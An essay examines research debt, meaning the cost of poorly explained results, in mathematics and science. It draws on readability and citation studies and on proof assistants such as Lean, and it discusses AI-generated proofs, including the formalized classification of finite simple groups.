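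Mathematicians seldom had to distinguish these goals before, because progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, which attracted students and eventually entered a textbook. The number of solved problems was therefore a tolerable measure of a field's health. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He expects AI to make progress on one goal less likely to bring progress on the others.

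The stages don't always come in Tao's order. Mathematicians quickly accepted Thurston's theorem on three-dimensional spaces and used it in their own work, partly because they trusted him, while much of the proof remained hard to find in print. Forcing entered the textbooks without an explanation that satisfied Chow. It is therefore safer to ask which stages people have completed for a given result than which stage it has reached.

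### What a proof assistant certifies

Checking is the only stage after discovery that has become largely mechanical. In 1994 Thurston thought formal proofs were still out of reach, but he expected interactive programs to help people write them before long. Mathematicians now use such programs, called proof assistants. In Lean, one of the most popular, they write both the statement and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by the rules of logic.

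According to *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026), the kernel certifies that the conclusion holds if the stated hypotheses do. The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant, or whether it is worth proving.

In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026), Tao described running into the first of these gaps. One of his projects needed a proof of an inequality, and the AI system AlphaProof quickly supplied one. But it had proved the wrong inequality, because the formal version divided whole numbers where it should have divided real numbers. In Lean, dividing the whole number 3 by the whole number 2 gives 1, so a term that should have been *n* to the power 3/2 became *n* to the power 1. Tao thought this was probably his own fault, because he hadn't reviewed an AI tool's translation of the statement carefully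 enough.

Checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) observes. But people can't completely delegate this check. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that if they used a second formal text to confirm the meaning of the first, somebody would still have to judge what the second means.

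The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous mathematical problem, and Lean accepted it because of a flaw in the kernel. The developers fixed the flaw one hour after receiving a report of it, according to their account, which skybrian reposted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Such failures are rare, and even when the kernel works, a much larger gap remains between checking a proof and understanding it.

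*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) argues that understanding used to be a by-product of checking. When people could confirm a proof only by reading it, they also learned something about why it worked. When a machine checks the proof, perhaps nobody learns why it works. AlphaGeometry, an AI system for geometry, solved one Olympiad problem in more than a hundred steps, many of which its developers called "extremely tedious to a human reader".

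*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) goes further and overstates the case by claiming that a machine-verified proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. Han and van Doorn (2019), in *A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis*, wrote Cohen's half of the result in Lean. Traditional presentations don't make it immediately clear which parts of the argument depend on working inside set theory, and translating the argument into another foundation helped to clarify this. But Han and van Doorn learned this by writing the formal proof, and a mathematician who receives one from a machine may learn much less. They also chose a version of forcing that avoids genericity, so their proof didn't answer Chow's question about genericity.

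Some checked results hardly need explaining. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as the rule that the order of two inputs doesn't matter, and determined for every pair whether one law implies the other. They checked all 22,028,942 answers in Lean. The team seems to have divided its effort sensibly. It left most answers unexplained, since nobody will read 22 million explanations and almost nothing is lost without them. But it reworked one proof, previously known only from computer searches, into a form humans could read, and it discovered some interesting new algebraic structures.

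### Verification debt and research debt

The backlog at the checking stage is called verification debt. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that this debt doesn't make a claim false, and that an unchecked idea creates none while people treat it as provisional. The debt begins when somebody bases a later claim or decision on the idea.

Suppose an AI system suggests an assumption, a researcher designs an experiment around it without examining it, and a second team builds on the outcome. If the assumption turns out to be wrong, both teams have to recheck their work. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that research groups keep a map of which claims depend on which, and that a named person check the important claims, or explicitly accept the risk, before the project moves on. They haven't tested the scheme, and they acknowledge that checking everything would halt research.

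A result can have research debt without verification debt, or the reverse. Thurston's theorems on foliations were sound but had research debt because newcomers found them very hard to learn. A well-written argument has verification debt if others rely on it and nobody has checked it. If Lean has accepted an AI-generated proof that nobody can explain, most of the verification debt is gone but all of the research debt remains.

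The two debts also differ in how people can reduce them. One reliable check is enough for everyone who trusts the checker, but even the best explanation leaves each reader with some of the interpretive labour. When people do the checking, research debt makes it harder, because a referee has to struggle through an obscure proof before judging it. Machine checking removes much of that work, but it also removes one of the few pressures on authors to write clearly, since they no longer need a referee to follow the argument.

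The mathematician Emily Riehl would instead use machine checking to relieve readers of some of the work that authors now leave to them. In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), a forum thread about AI-written proofs, she suggested that authors add formal versions of their most delicate arguments, so that the written paper could concentrate on the high-level ideas. This would work only if authors used the freed space to explain, and the formal check gives them no particular reason to.

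### Whether failing to explain means failing to understand

Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a result is badly written up or whether nobody, including the author, has digested it. They might be able to tell by treating a bad explanation as a sign of poor understanding. Olah and Carter say only that the two often go together, but many people go further and claim that anyone who can't explain something doesn't understand it.

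Thurston is a good counterexample to the stronger version. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. Other parts were quick for analysts and slow for topologists, and some took everyone there at least an hour. His own understanding was the same whoever was listening. He wrote that "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community". His work also held up when others wrote it out. For example, he never finished his manuscript on a theorem about rational maps, but Adrien Douady and John Hubbard wrote a proof that followed his outline.

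Other unexplained claims did not hold up. Jaffe and Quinn recall that in 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory. When no proof had appeared after two years, Jaffe and two colleagues resumed their own work on it and eventually proved the result in two ways. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement. By contrast, Andrei Kolmogorov's 1954 outline of a theorem in mechanics did touch on the main ideas. Mathematicians could see this in retrospect, but at the time most of them thought the outline wasn't enough to reconstruct a proof. Complete proofs followed in 1959 and 1962. Readers who had only the announcements couldn't easily have told which one to trust.

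The best way to find out is to question the author. Tao proposes that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a machine has verified it. A talk is a better test than a paper because the audience can ask questions. Experts also share much of the background, so an author who can't explain a proof to them has a weaker excuse than one whose paper confuses outsiders. Thurston would have passed this test with the right audience. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn called him a mathematician of extraordinary power and warned him against generalizing from his own experience. Their warning applies here too, because most mathematicians who write baffling papers don't have his ability.

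People can pass Tao's test without having fully digested an idea. Set theorists can give expert talks on forcing and use it to prove new theorems, but Chow complained that even their explanations don't show how anyone could have found the method. Someone can follow every step of a proof, or even use its method fluently, without seeing why the method was a natural thing to try. Olah and Carter's cautious "often" is therefore reasonable. An author's failure to explain an idea is weak evidence of a mistake, and better evidence that the idea could still be made simpler.

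### When an explanation is too smooth

Tao also thinks that authors can polish an explanation too much. When mathematicians write up their own work, the parts they found hard usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a sudden change of notation. He calls these traces natural friction and argues that they show readers where to slow down. Typos, awkward phrasing and disorganization are artificial friction. An AI system that polishes a proof may remove both kinds and make the difficult steps look as easy as the routine ones, so that the text is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

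His example is a page from a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, which Tao had covered in notes when he was younger and very frustrated. By struggling through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and in time he looked forward to reading them. But Tao is an exceptional reader, and people who gave up on Bourgain's papers have no similar success to report. His experience also doesn't show that he would have learned less from a clearer paper.

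The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in the 1990s for conditions that make learning slower or harder at first but help people retain more. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they remembered. The students who reread the passages recalled more than the others after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%).

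*Are Good Texts Always Better?* (McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues, 1996) varied the texts themselves. Readers who knew little about the subject learned more when the text spelled out how its ideas were connected. More knowledgeable readers did better on questions requiring deeper understanding when the text left them some gaps to fill. This fits Tao's experience with Bourgain and that of graduate students who gave up on foliations.

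Easy texts can also make readers overconfident. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, Scharrer and colleagues (2017) gave laypeople real articles written for either the general public or experts. Readers agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgement of them. Similarly, an easy explanation of an AI-generated proof could make mathematicians think they understand the proof when they don't.

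None of this justifies bad writing. The students who practised remembering spent their effort on the content of a passage they could read easily. Difficulties unrelated to the content are less promising. Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan reported in 2011 that students remembered more of what they read in hard-to-read fonts, but a 2018 meta-analysis of such experiments by Xie, Zhou and Liu found no overall benefit. Bjork has stressed that many difficulties are undesirable, and that even a useful one does harm if the learner lacks the background to overcome it.

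Difficulty is useful when it makes readers work on the idea, for instance by predicting the next step or trying an example. It is needless when they have to guess what an undefined symbol means or what background the author assumed. Thurston's papers on foliations created needless difficulty by leaving background unexplained. Authors can deliberately keep the benefits of difficulty by saying which step is hard and describing their failed attempts.

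AI systems could provide such material too. In Buzzard's thread, Eric Vergo, a former engineer, pointed out that they can store every failed attempt. Tao agreed, saying that one such system's intermediate attempts had in some ways interested him more than its final results. Chow replied that a record of every misstep clutters a paper and can make it much harder to understand, so somebody still has to choose the instructive ones. The experiments offer little guidance on how to choose, because they mostly tested students and laypeople on short texts, which is very different from a seminar spending three weeks on one section of Thurston's notes.

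## What studies of science show about the cost of poor explanation

Researchers can fall behind their field because it publishes too many papers, or because each paper takes too long to understand. The cost formula multiplies the hours per paper by the number of colleagues, so doubling the number of papers strains a reader as much as doubling the time each one takes. Evidence that researchers are struggling to keep up therefore doesn't show that poor explanation is the reason. To separate the two causes, a study would have to change only the explanation, or at least compare fields of similar size, and hardly any studies do.

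### Abstracts that are harder to read

Scientific abstracts have become harder to read, as measured by the standard readability formulas. *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues, 2017) analysed 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015 in 123 highly cited journals, mostly in biology and medicine. Its main measure was the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is lower for texts with longer words and sentences. A text scoring 100 suits a child of 10 or 11, and one scoring between 0 and 30 suits a college graduate. The share of abstracts scoring below zero rose from 14% in 1960 to 22% in 2015.

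In the statistical model, the readability score falls by 0.19 points a year, or nearly ten points in half a century. A second formula, which counts words that aren't on a list of common ones, also showed abstracts becoming harder to read. Only two of the 123 journals clearly became easier. The correlation between the year and the average score is −0.93, but this overstates how closely the scores of individual abstracts follow the trend, because yearly averages leave out the large differences between abstracts from the same year.

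The main weakness is the Flesch score, which would stay the same if somebody shuffled the words within each sentence. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues acknowledge that readability formulas ignore the complexity of the ideas and the coherence of the text, and that rewriting a text just to improve its score doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand.

Plavén-Sigray and colleagues also considered why readability scores fell. Abstracts with more authors are harder to read, and papers have more authors than they used to, but the decline was the same whatever the number of authors. They then tested whether scientists increasingly share a general jargon. They listed 2,138 words that are common in scientific abstracts but belong to no particular subject, such as "furthermore" and "novel", and found that these had become more frequent. Another possible explanation is that scientific knowledge has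 grown and takes more complex language to describe. They couldn't test this directly, but they argue that it can't fully explain the decline, because new discoveries don't require more general jargon.

This is a good argument that part of the decline was avoidable. However, the words that support it, such as "furthermore", are the least likely to slow a specialist down. Technical words may take up far more of readers' time, and the growth of knowledge remains a plausible explanation for their part in the decline.

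Other studies found less uniform results. *Evaluation by Citation* compared abstracts from 1960–1974 with abstracts from 1990–2004 in nine sets of articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Eight sets became harder to read, by small to moderate amounts, while articles in the *Lancet* became easier. *Readability of the 100 Most-Cited Neuroimaging Papers Assessed by Common Readability Formulae* found no effect of publication year on readability, though papers chosen for their success are weak evidence about ordinary ones.

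The most recent data come from *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023*, which covers 198,201 abstracts published between January 2000 and September 2025. Their Flesch scores rose by about two points in total until October 2023, then fell by about five points in under two years. The scores also became much more varied. The change came roughly a year after the release of ChatGPT, so language models are an obvious possible cause, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The earlier rise also shows that the decline Plavén-Sigray and colleagues found isn't universal.

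### Jargon and citations

If poor explanation puts readers off, badly explained papers should have less influence. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers*, looked for this effect in 21,486 articles on caves. Geologists, biologists and archaeologists all study caves, and they often disagree about terms. Articles with proportionally more jargon in the title and abstract were cited less. According to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021), none of the papers with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title, and in almost all of them jargon made up less than 1% of the abstract.

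The weakness of this evidence is that papers on narrow subjects tend to use more jargon. A paper classifying one family of cave beetles needs more technical terms than a paper on how caves form, and it would have fewer readers even if it were well written. The number of papers is a less likely explanation, since articles on caves all compete in the same literature, but the data can't separate unclear papers from specialized ones.

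Studies of other fields disagree on whether clear writing is associated with more or fewer citations. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested whether papers in several disciplines were cited more when they followed common writing advice. Following half of the recommendations, including the usual ones about brevity and clarity, was associated with significantly fewer citations. Perhaps this is because longer abstracts contain more of the terms people search for.

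Citations are a poor measure of research debt. A badly explained paper that everybody needs will collect many citations and also waste more of its readers' time than an obscure one. Thurston's unfinished work on three-dimensional spaces, for example, was both influential and hard to learn.

### An experiment with edited papers

*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) is the study that comes closest to a causal test. Two professional editors reworked 30 papers by economics PhD students at New Zealand universities, concentrating on the title, abstract and introduction. For each paper, the first editor improved the structure and the second polished the sentences, which took six hours in total. The students then checked that the edits had preserved the meaning.

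Thirty economists each judged five of the papers in their original version and five others in their edited version. None of them saw both versions of a paper or knew that any had been edited, and only six guessed afterwards that the study was about writing. A separate group of 18 writing experts rated the edited papers 0.6 standard deviations better written than the originals.

The economists rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations better overall, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference than an original, which they accepted 59% of the time, and they rated the edited papers' chances of publication in a good journal 4.1 percentage points higher. They also seemed less inclined to reject the edited papers without review, but that difference could be chance. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a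 finding that former colleagues of an editor at the *Journal of Human Resources* were 3.7 percentage points more likely to get past the first decision there.

Feld and colleagues conclude that editing is particularly useful for poorly written papers. The economists' ratings rose by 0.29 standard deviations for the half of the papers that started out worse and by 0.12 for the better half. But with so few papers, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.41), so the conclusion is plausible but not established.

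The economics in each pair of papers was the same, so neither the volume of research nor the difficulty of the subject can explain the result. But the experiment tests something narrower than research debt. The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, acting as gatekeepers who have to form a quick impression, and nobody asked whether they had understood the paper or could use it. The editors had no training in economics, so they could improve the exposition but could hardly digest an idea that the student had left rough.

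The result also doesn't show whether poor writing or smooth writing misled the economists. Poor writing may have made them underrate good work, in which case a field wrongly rejects some results because they are badly explained. Or smooth writing may have made them overrate the work, just as easy articles in the experiment by Scharrer and colleagues made laypeople too confident. In that case, good editing helps weak papers get past the referees.

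J. Scott Armstrong found the opposite in 1980, when he rewrote the conclusions of four management papers and experts thought less of the clearer versions. Feld and colleagues give good reasons to trust their own result more: they used the full text of 30 papers and professional editors, and attitudes to plain writing have changed since 1980. There is less evidence on whether clearer writing helps readers understand a paper. Feld and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Freeling and colleagues in which undergraduates understood abstracts from health sciences, physics and politics better after the writing was improved, and felt more confident that they had understood them. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with similar results for academics. But an abstract is only a paragraph, and most of the work of understanding a paper is in reading the rest of it.

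### More to learn, and more to follow

Economists have also studied the learning that Olah and Carter compare to climbing a mountain, but with a focus on how much there is to learn. In *The burden of knowledge and the 'death of the Renaissance man'* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that if knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer or by specializing more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams. Jones built a formal model of this and compared it with records of many inventors. Over time, the age at first invention rose, inventors became more specialized, and their teams grew larger. Longer doctorates and more collaboration among academics also fit the model.

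These trends don't show how much of the burden is avoidable. Inventors could be starting later because there is more to learn, because the same material is taught badly, or because employers demand more degrees. Jones's model assumes only the first. His data are also compatible with Olah and Carter's argument, since the burden may remain high because nobody has yet written the clear explanations that would reduce it.

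Jones's model also predicts slower economic growth, which has more competing explanations. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a LessWrong post, suggests that growth could slow despite more research funding because scientific institutions waste the extra money or because good ideas face more obstacles on the way to becoming products.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that the volume of publication matters. It uses 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to compare years in which a field published few papers with years in which it published many. In larger fields, the most-cited papers hardly change. The predicted correlation between one year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000.

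Citations also become more concentrated as a field grows. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%.

Large fields tend to be old, and an old field may have settled on its classics for good reasons. Chu and Evans tested this in the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. When they held subject and year constant, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. This effect is little more than a third of what the raw figures suggest. Individual authors in electrical engineering also cited the top papers somewhat more often when the field was larger, so the change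 isn't due only to younger researchers having different habits.

Two of their six findings are weaker because they rely on a disputed index. Both are that papers in large fields rarely "disrupt" earlier work, where a paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the papers it built on. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) criticizes this measure because reference lists have grown longer over the years. Later authors are therefore more likely to cite the older papers as well, and the index can fall even if research is as original as before. The findings about the most-cited papers don't depend on the index.

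Chu and Evans measured how many papers there were, but not how well they were explained. Whether better explanation would help depends on which of their two proposed mechanisms is at work. In the first, overloaded readers stop judging new ideas on their merits and instead classify each paper by its relation to famous ones. Clearer papers would help because readers could consider more of them in the same time. In the second, new ideas arrive so quickly that they compete for attention and none spreads through the whole field. Clearer writing would help much less with that, since clear papers would still compete with one another. Chu and Evans don't determine how much each mechanism contributes, and they say their analysis can't rule out other causes.

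### What a review does to the papers it summarizes

A good review article helps with both problems because it gives readers fewer texts to read and explains how the results fit together. *Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021) examines what happens to the papers that a review covers. They collected 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. They counted only articles in Annual Reviews journals as reviews; that publisher invites experts to summarize their fields.

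A typical paper is expected to receive about 11% fewer citations in every year after such a review first mentions it, not counting citations from reviews. The papers that reviews actually cited differ from the typical paper, and their median predicted loss is larger, at nearly 40% for each review. Authors usually cite the review instead. But about 30% of the papers gain citations. These tend to connect separate clusters of work, and they become central to the topic after the review.

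Most of this loss of citations could be a sign that research debt is falling. If a newcomer can read one review instead of forty papers, those papers should lose citations. But people may also cite a review for convenience without reading it, or lose sight of disagreements that the reviewer smoothed over. McMahan and McFarland think reviews do suppress many of a field's central debates. Citation counts don't measure whether readers understood the topic better.

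It is also uncertain whether reviews cause the papers they cover to lose citations. Editors may commission a review just when a topic has peaked, in which case its papers would have lost citations anyway. McMahan and McFarland adjust for the normal rise and fall of a paper's citations, and for how often other authors cite it alongside papers that reviews cover. These adjustments weaken the objection but don't eliminate it, because reviews weren't assigned to topics at random. Still, the study qualifies Olah and Carter's complaint that distillers get no credit. Experts who write an invited review for a prestigious journal do get credit, some of which would otherwise have gone to the people whose work they explain.

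Reviews are useful only if their authors have digested the material. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) describes a surge in computer-science surveys on arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before peer review, and attributes much of it to language models that can draft a literature review in minutes. The title compares this to an attack that floods a website with requests until it can no longer serve real visitors. A survey that lists papers without explaining them adds to researchers' reading without saving them any work.

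On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) a stricter rule for its computer-science category, which now considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media reported that arXiv made the change because many submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues". 404 Media overstated the rule when it said arXiv would no longer accept such papers at all, since authors can still post them after peer review.

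The rule is a reasonable defence against noise, but it also slows honest distillation. A researcher can post a new experiment immediately, while someone who spends a year making sense of a hundred experiments has to wait for referees. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* proposes replacing one-off surveys with "Dynamic Live Surveys" that a community maintains. That would reduce the number of surveys without discouraging people from writing explanations.

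### The hours nobody has counted

No study seems to have measured how many hours a field loses to a badly explained result. The best-known figure for research waste is Chalmers and Glasziou's 2009 estimate that 85% of research investment is avoidably wasted. That estimate concerns medical research, and it includes badly designed and unpublished studies as well as badly reported ones. Lee (2026) cites it in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* to argue for publishing failed experiments, which would save people from repeating them but wouldn't make any paper easier to follow.

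Researchers could measure how many hours readers lose to poor explanation with a longer version of the experiment by Feld and colleagues. They would randomly give specialists either an original paper or a thorough rewrite, ask them to apply the result to a new problem, and record how long they took. Even small savings would justify some rewriting, since six hours of editing is made up if 72 readers each save five minutes. But finding a clearer way to think about the idea as well may take weeks.

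The number of readers is harder to establish. Download counts include people who only glance at a paper, and citation counts leave out people who study it and never cite it. Timing readers would also miss those who give up after a page or never start, like the mathematicians who stayed away from foliations.

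## Research debt in mathematics, before and after AI proofs

No one has measured how much time readers lose to badly explained proofs, but the history of a single theorem can show how much mathematicians left unexplained and who explained it later. Mathematics is an old field with shared definitions and a strict standard of proof, so its research debt can't come from being new or from disagreement about what counts as a result.

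### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which performing any two in a row gives another member, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, compares simple groups to prime numbers, because other finite groups break down into them roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists every finite simple group. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), it contains the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, the alternating groups for five or more symbols, sixteen other infinite families "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

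That statement takes one sentence, but its proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages, spread across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Scientific American reported in 2015 that some people put the length closer to 10,000 pages. Estimates that differ by thousands of pages suggest that few experts have read the whole proof.

The mathematicians who proved the classification of finite simple groups worked in different decades and did not share notation, definitions or background assumptions (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, although one case was missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, in two volumes totalling about 1,220 pages. Mathematicians had by then relied on the theorem for 21 years without a complete proof. *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker's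 history of the project, draws attention to the roles that trust and consensus played in it.

The proof had both verification debt, from the missing case, and research debt, from the scattered literature. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began to reduce both in the 1980s by rewriting the proof in one consistent series of books. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) calls this task Herculean. Gorenstein died in 1992, and the tenth volume appeared in 2023. Participants in a discussion on the Lean community's chat archive (2024) described this second-generation proof as close to completion, at about 5,000 pages. The rewriting has already taken longer than the three decades of work before Gorenstein's announcement. Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon also published a 350-page overview in 2011 of how the parts of the proof fit together.

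The debt did surprisingly little damage to most people who use the theorem, because they need only its list of groups. To prove something about every finite simple group, a mathematician can often check each family on the list without knowing why the list is complete. The debt hinders the few who want to check the proof, simplify it or reuse its methods. A mature field can therefore carry an enormous debt for decades if the unexplained result has a clear statement that people can use without understanding the proof.

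### What the computer-checked version paid

In the same 2024 discussion, one participant suggested that translating the classification into Lean, the proof assistant, should become a standard challenge for AI, and thought the proof was so long that people had no hope of doing it. *FormaTheoria* (August 2026), by a team based largely at Tsinghua University, describes an AI system that formalized four of the theorems on which the classification depends, in about 994,000 lines of Lean. Formalizing just one of the four, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had earlier taken 15 people six years.

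On 26 October, the company Axiom Math released a complete version. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They found many errors in the published papers, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables, and hypotheses authors had forgotten to state. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Since the 1950s, mathematicians had tried to identify simple groups through their involutions, the elements that cancel themselves when applied twice. The centralizer *C* of an involution *t* consists of all the elements that commute with *t*. A normal subgroup is, roughly, one that can serve as a layer when a group breaks down into simpler ones, and Cook writes *O*(*G*) for the largest normal subgroup of *G* with an odd number of elements. A group *G* is unbalanced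 if, for some involution *t*, *O*(*C*) does not lie inside *O*(*G*).

For example, the rearrangements of seven cards that amount to an even number of swaps form a group. One of them, *t*, swaps card 1 with 2 and card 3 with 4. The three rearrangements that cycle cards 5, 6 and 7, counting the one that leaves them in place, commute with *t* and form the odd part of its centralizer. The whole group is simple, so its own odd part contains only the rearrangement that moves no cards. The group is therefore unbalanced. The theorem classifies all unbalanced groups, and the larger proof needs it to show that the list is complete.

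John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem relied on a false claim. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the agents found a counterexample in PSL₂(49), a group of two-by-two matrices over a number system with 49 elements. Axiom then worked with Lyons and Solomon to close the gap with a new theorem, which they proved using a theory Solomon had developed in 1976. The Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification are both true, but the false step had stood for forty years in a proof that many other papers depend on. This is a good example of research debt hiding verification debt, because errors are less likely to be corrected when few people can follow the argument.

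Axiom's work cleared most of the verification debt but much less of the research debt. The Lean code has nearly 2,900 lines for every page of the original proof, though a good part of it covers background that the original proof assumed. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formalization follows the first-generation proof, so it preserves the structure that Lyons and Solomon have spent forty years replacing. Readers do gain an interactive map showing which papers supply which statements, and Axiom has promised a full list of errata, which will spare specialists some searching. Axiom's written explanation covers much less than the formalization. As Cook points out, the accompanying paper is about the Unbalanced Group Theorem, not the whole classification.

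### Freedman's disc theorem

Topologists came closer to losing a much shorter proof, Michael Freedman's 1981 proof of the disc theorem. The theorem made it possible to classify a large family of four-dimensional spaces and earned Freedman a Fields Medal. In five or more dimensions, mathematicians can often remove an unwanted crossing between two surfaces by sliding one of them across a disc. In four dimensions the disc tends to cross itself, and repairing that crossing creates new ones. Freedman repeated the repair infinitely many times and proved that the limit contains a disc that doesn't cross itself, although it may be too crinkled for calculus to apply.

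Freedman's 1982 paper was 97 pages long. A small group of experts became convinced that the argument worked. Other topologists then used its consequences, much as group theorists used the list of simple groups, but few people learned the proof itself. Freedman published a reworked version with Frank Quinn in 1990, but newcomers found that book hard too. In 2013 Freedman went through the proof again in a series of lectures, which topologists in Bonn followed by video. A group of mostly younger mathematicians turned the lectures into *The Disc Embedding Theorem* (2021), a book of nearly 500 pages edited by Stefan Behrens, Boldizsár Kalmár, Min Hoon Kim, Mark Powell and Arunima Ray.

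Clearing this debt didn't require a new theorem, but it took many people several years, even though they could still ask Freedman what he had meant. In another twenty years they might have had to reconstruct it without him. The explanation is about five times as long as the paper, whereas the second-generation classification is a third of the length of the first. Freedman's paper left out too much, and the first classification was too repetitive and scattered, so a proof's length is a poor guide to how much debt it carries.

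### Proofs that arrive faster than readers

The research debts of the classification and the disc theorem built up over decades, and at least a few people always understood each part. In 2026, AI systems began to produce important proofs in days or hours. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe how fluids move, and the solution shows that a smooth flow under a smooth external force can break down in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, 10,000 autonomous agents took part in the search.

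Celik and Al-Hashimi note that mathematicians were still trying to understand that long manuscript a month later, when OpenAI released hundreds more. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, produced from attempts on about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. These took about three hours of computation on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. At one working week per manuscript, a mathematician would need about 14 years to understand them all. The results had reached different stages of checking, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them.

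AI-generated manuscripts change how research debt grows. In the cost formula, a field gains papers by gaining researchers, and every new author is also a reader who can explain things to others. An AI-generated manuscript gives everyone more to read without adding such a reader. The field can ignore many of the 722 manuscripts, but somebody first has to find out which ones matter.

Mathematicians had trouble keeping up with new work even before AI proofs. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) points out that many good papers have never been cited and that editors often struggle to find a single referee, even for great work. He expects AI to make this much worse. On 11 September, 25 Fields medalists published a statement calling the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned", and more than 7,400 researchers endorsed it within days. Their complaint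 is broader than research debt, but part of it is that treating famous problems as benchmarks harms mathematics as a science.

### How AI accounts differ from mathematicians' papers

The only problem would be the volume of results if AI systems explained them as well as people do. In *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, Ding (2026) tried to measure the difference on 11 problems, including Navier–Stokes, for which AI systems had reported solutions or major advances. The study compares the AI accounts with 58 human papers on the same problems, in 31 pairs matched for length.

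Ding trained a separate statistical model for each of six features. The model for explaining methods, for example, learned which words and phrases distinguish methods papers from announcements of results, then used them to score each text. Ding expressed the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the human papers on a problem vary.

| Feature | AI texts compared with human papers | 95% interval |
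|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Stating uncertainty and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raising further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

Taken at face value, the differences mean that the AI texts mostly cover the result and include little of what other mathematicians would need to build on it. Removing any one problem from the sample did not reverse any of these differences.

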